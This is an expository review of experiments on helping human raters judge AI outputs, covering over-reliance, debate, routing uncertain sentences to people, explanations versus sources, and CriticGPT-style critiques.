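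Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That half was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups would have done as well by copying its answers. For the items GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment didn't measure how much better they would have done without it. But the results give a reason to show people evidence before the AI's answer, or instead of it.

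In the DeepMind study's later experiments, which people from the earlier ones could join, quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the same 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Practice probably explains much of the improvement in unaided rating, and raters who have learned to find the evidence may gain little from help that is useful to beginners. However, the later groups may also have differed from the earlier ones in other ways.

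Offering raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not solve the problem either. It raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on cases the assistant got wrong, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those cases than unaided raters with the same bonus. All kinds of help also made rating slower. Raters took longest with search results alone, perhaps because they had to find the relevant passages themselves.

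### Two opposed arguments

In the debate condition, raters saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This largely prevented over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit of the assistant's correct verdicts. Raters did about as well as people with no help whether the assistant's verdict was right or wrong, which suggests that many ignored the arguments. Together, the two fact-checks were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and the assistant had no training in arguing for an assigned side. Neither side could answer the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

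Debate had looked better in an experiment described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The researchers hired members of New York University's debating team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. However, Jain and colleagues cite several experiments in which debate helped much less once judges had the same information as the debaters, and the raters in their own study could look up the facts.

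Comparing debate with a single adviser can also make debate look better than it is. In some experiments, the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant would normally argue for its own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a method like debate beat this more realistic adviser. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people consulted an older OpenAI model. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone scored 75%.

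Opposing arguments may be more useful when someone is already too trusting. Srinivasan (2025) tested an assistant with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Giving supporting explanations when a person's trust was low and counter-explanations when trust was high cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. A rating system could do the same only if it could estimate each rater's trust well and avoid arguing raters out of correct judgements.

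### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues also tried having the AI rate the sentences on which it was confident and people rate the rest. This resembles uncertainty sampling, except that it aims to produce accurate ratings rather than choose informative training examples. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7% and individual unaided raters on 75.1%. Taking the majority of the human ratings for each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%.

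People could still add something because their errors differed from the AI's. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Replacing the AI's ratings with theirs corrected a net

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 sentences

and raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. With quotations, the human majority reached 84.5% on the uncertain sentences, for an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

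The two points that quotations seem to add to the gain from routing may partly reflect practice. The comparison uses unaided ratings from the first experiment and assisted ratings from a later one, which people with earlier practice could join. In the last experiments, where the groups had a more equal chance of having practised, routing reached 90.3% with unaided ratings, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the assistant's full output and confidence. Helping people rate the sentences therefore added very little to the benefit of choosing which sentences they should rate.

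The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain may be smaller on new material. Routing also does not correct the AI's confident errors. The reported averages imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, which leaves about 125 errors, more than the roughly 111 among the uncertain sentences. As with the sarcastic complaints that uncertainty sampling missed, people would see these errors only if the system also sent some confident cases for review.

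### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also found that sources and explanations had different effects in a question-answering experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with the help of replies from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared the replies with GPT-4o and took the source links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. No model learned from the participants' answers.

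| What the reply contained | Accuracy, chatbot right | Accuracy, chatbot wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Sources improved accuracy both when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often in both cases, the same effect they had on people labelling income profiles. They still raised average accuracy, because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. The loss may have been small partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test. Participants already accepted 78.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation, which left little room for explanations to increase that share.

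Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong and supplied links, participants who opened at least one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so reading the sources did not necessarily cause the difference. The DeepMind assistant displayed its quotations directly, so raters did not have to open a link to read them.

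A contradiction in an explanation can also reveal that the answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, and 16.7% when it was consistent. Even with a contradiction, about 70% of responses agreed with the chatbot. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions could account for some of this gap.

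Si and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in a smaller fact-checking experiment, published in 2024, with 16 people per condition. Kim and colleagues summarise it as finding that a language model's explanations increased over-reliance, and that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce it. The experiment also tested explanations for both possible verdicts. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that such contrasting explanations can reduce over-reliance but make people reject more good advice, much as their own debate format did.

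A newer study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found similar results. Explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on AI predictions but did not improve their average accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The persuasive explanations also slowed decisions.

### Where explanations helped

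The logic questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), are the main exception. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right on six out of ten. Those who saw its explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answers, and they were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Students who saw explanations by human experts were 55.5% accurate.

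The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people find the missing panel in a pattern. They divided 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and the others saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a saliency map or the probability of each option. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Students working alone scored 24.6%. The groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of help.

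With written explanations, people replaced the AI's wrong answer with the right one in 13 of 80 decisions. This recovery rate of 16.2% was the lowest of the four kinds of help, compared with 37.5% for probabilities. According to the paper's August 2026 revision, the differences in recovery across the four were not significant (p = 0.055). The puzzle experiment therefore does not establish that explanations caused over-reliance, but with 20 people per group, it does not rule out a large effect either.

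A smaller experiment with 27 students separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the answer, and finally saw a written explanation or a saliency map. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. That increase would mislead someone using confidence to decide which human ratings to keep.

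Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns. An explanation of a puzzle has to put shapes and positions into words. But the experiments used different models, ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the explained puzzles, so the explanations may also have differed in quality. The paper also gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy on the logic questions. One is probably a copying error, so the strength of the recovery result is uncertain.

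These findings limit the conclusions that the DeepMind study can support. Its fact-checking task, unlike the logic questions, depended on information outside the text, and a plausible account of that information could mislead someone who did not look it up. Routing may work less well on the logic questions because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so a confidence threshold would have kept many of its mistakes from reaching people.

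### Critiques as help for raters

A critique lists possible faults in an answer instead of arguing for a verdict on it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to write critiques of computer code. CriticGPT quotes a passage and explains what might be wrong, so the rater knows where to look and can then read or run the code.

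CriticGPT learned from human ratings in much the same way as ChatGPT:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They used an existing critic to check that the bugs were hard to find.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of the code, and contractors rated them.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques with high predicted ratings.

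Inserting bugs gave the contractors a known fault to look for. Without one, they might prefer a convincing critique that missed the real problem or invented another. For code without inserted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and training on those ratings produced worse critics.

At the end, a search procedure chose among candidate critiques using

score = predicted reward + k · number of highlighted passages

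A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. A rater who believes a false report may mark down good code.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the bugs itself. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues note that more skilled people could probably outperform the critics. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that unaided raters had called flawless.

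Other contractors edited critiques drafted by CriticGPT. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones. Together, the contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the contractors mainly removed false alarms. That is useful in a rating system, but it doesn't help much with faults CriticGPT overlooks.

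This is better evidence for critiques than for explanations in general, because contractors visibly rejected some of the advice. It is limited to people reviewing code, which they could test. Ratings from real contractors trained the critic, but the study measured the critiques and did not compare chatbots trained on ratings made with and without critiques.

More recent projects also use critiques in the other direction, to give a model a person's reasons. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators criticise a model's description of a video, and the model uses the critique to write the final version. The critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. For example, "the camera movement is wrong" would identify a fault, but "the camera moves left, not right" would let the model correct it. The researchers also made copies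 of good critiques, each with one type of flaw, to measure how much each requirement matters. Because the model revises the description directly from the critique, a bad critique can have a visible effect at once, unlike a rating.

*EnGRICH* (2026) brings human critiques into the reward model. Its reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them, and its training uses critiques by people as well as their choices. To test whether the model has picked up their reasons, the researchers use GPT-5.5 to turn each human critique into a checklist and match it with the model's points. With M matched points, a points from the model and h on the human checklist, the score is

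F1 = 2M / (a + h)

If the model makes five points and three of them match a checklist of four, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. A reward model that chose the right answer for unrelated reasons would score close to zero, although it would look correct if judged only by its choice. A fault that both the person and the model missed does not affect the score.
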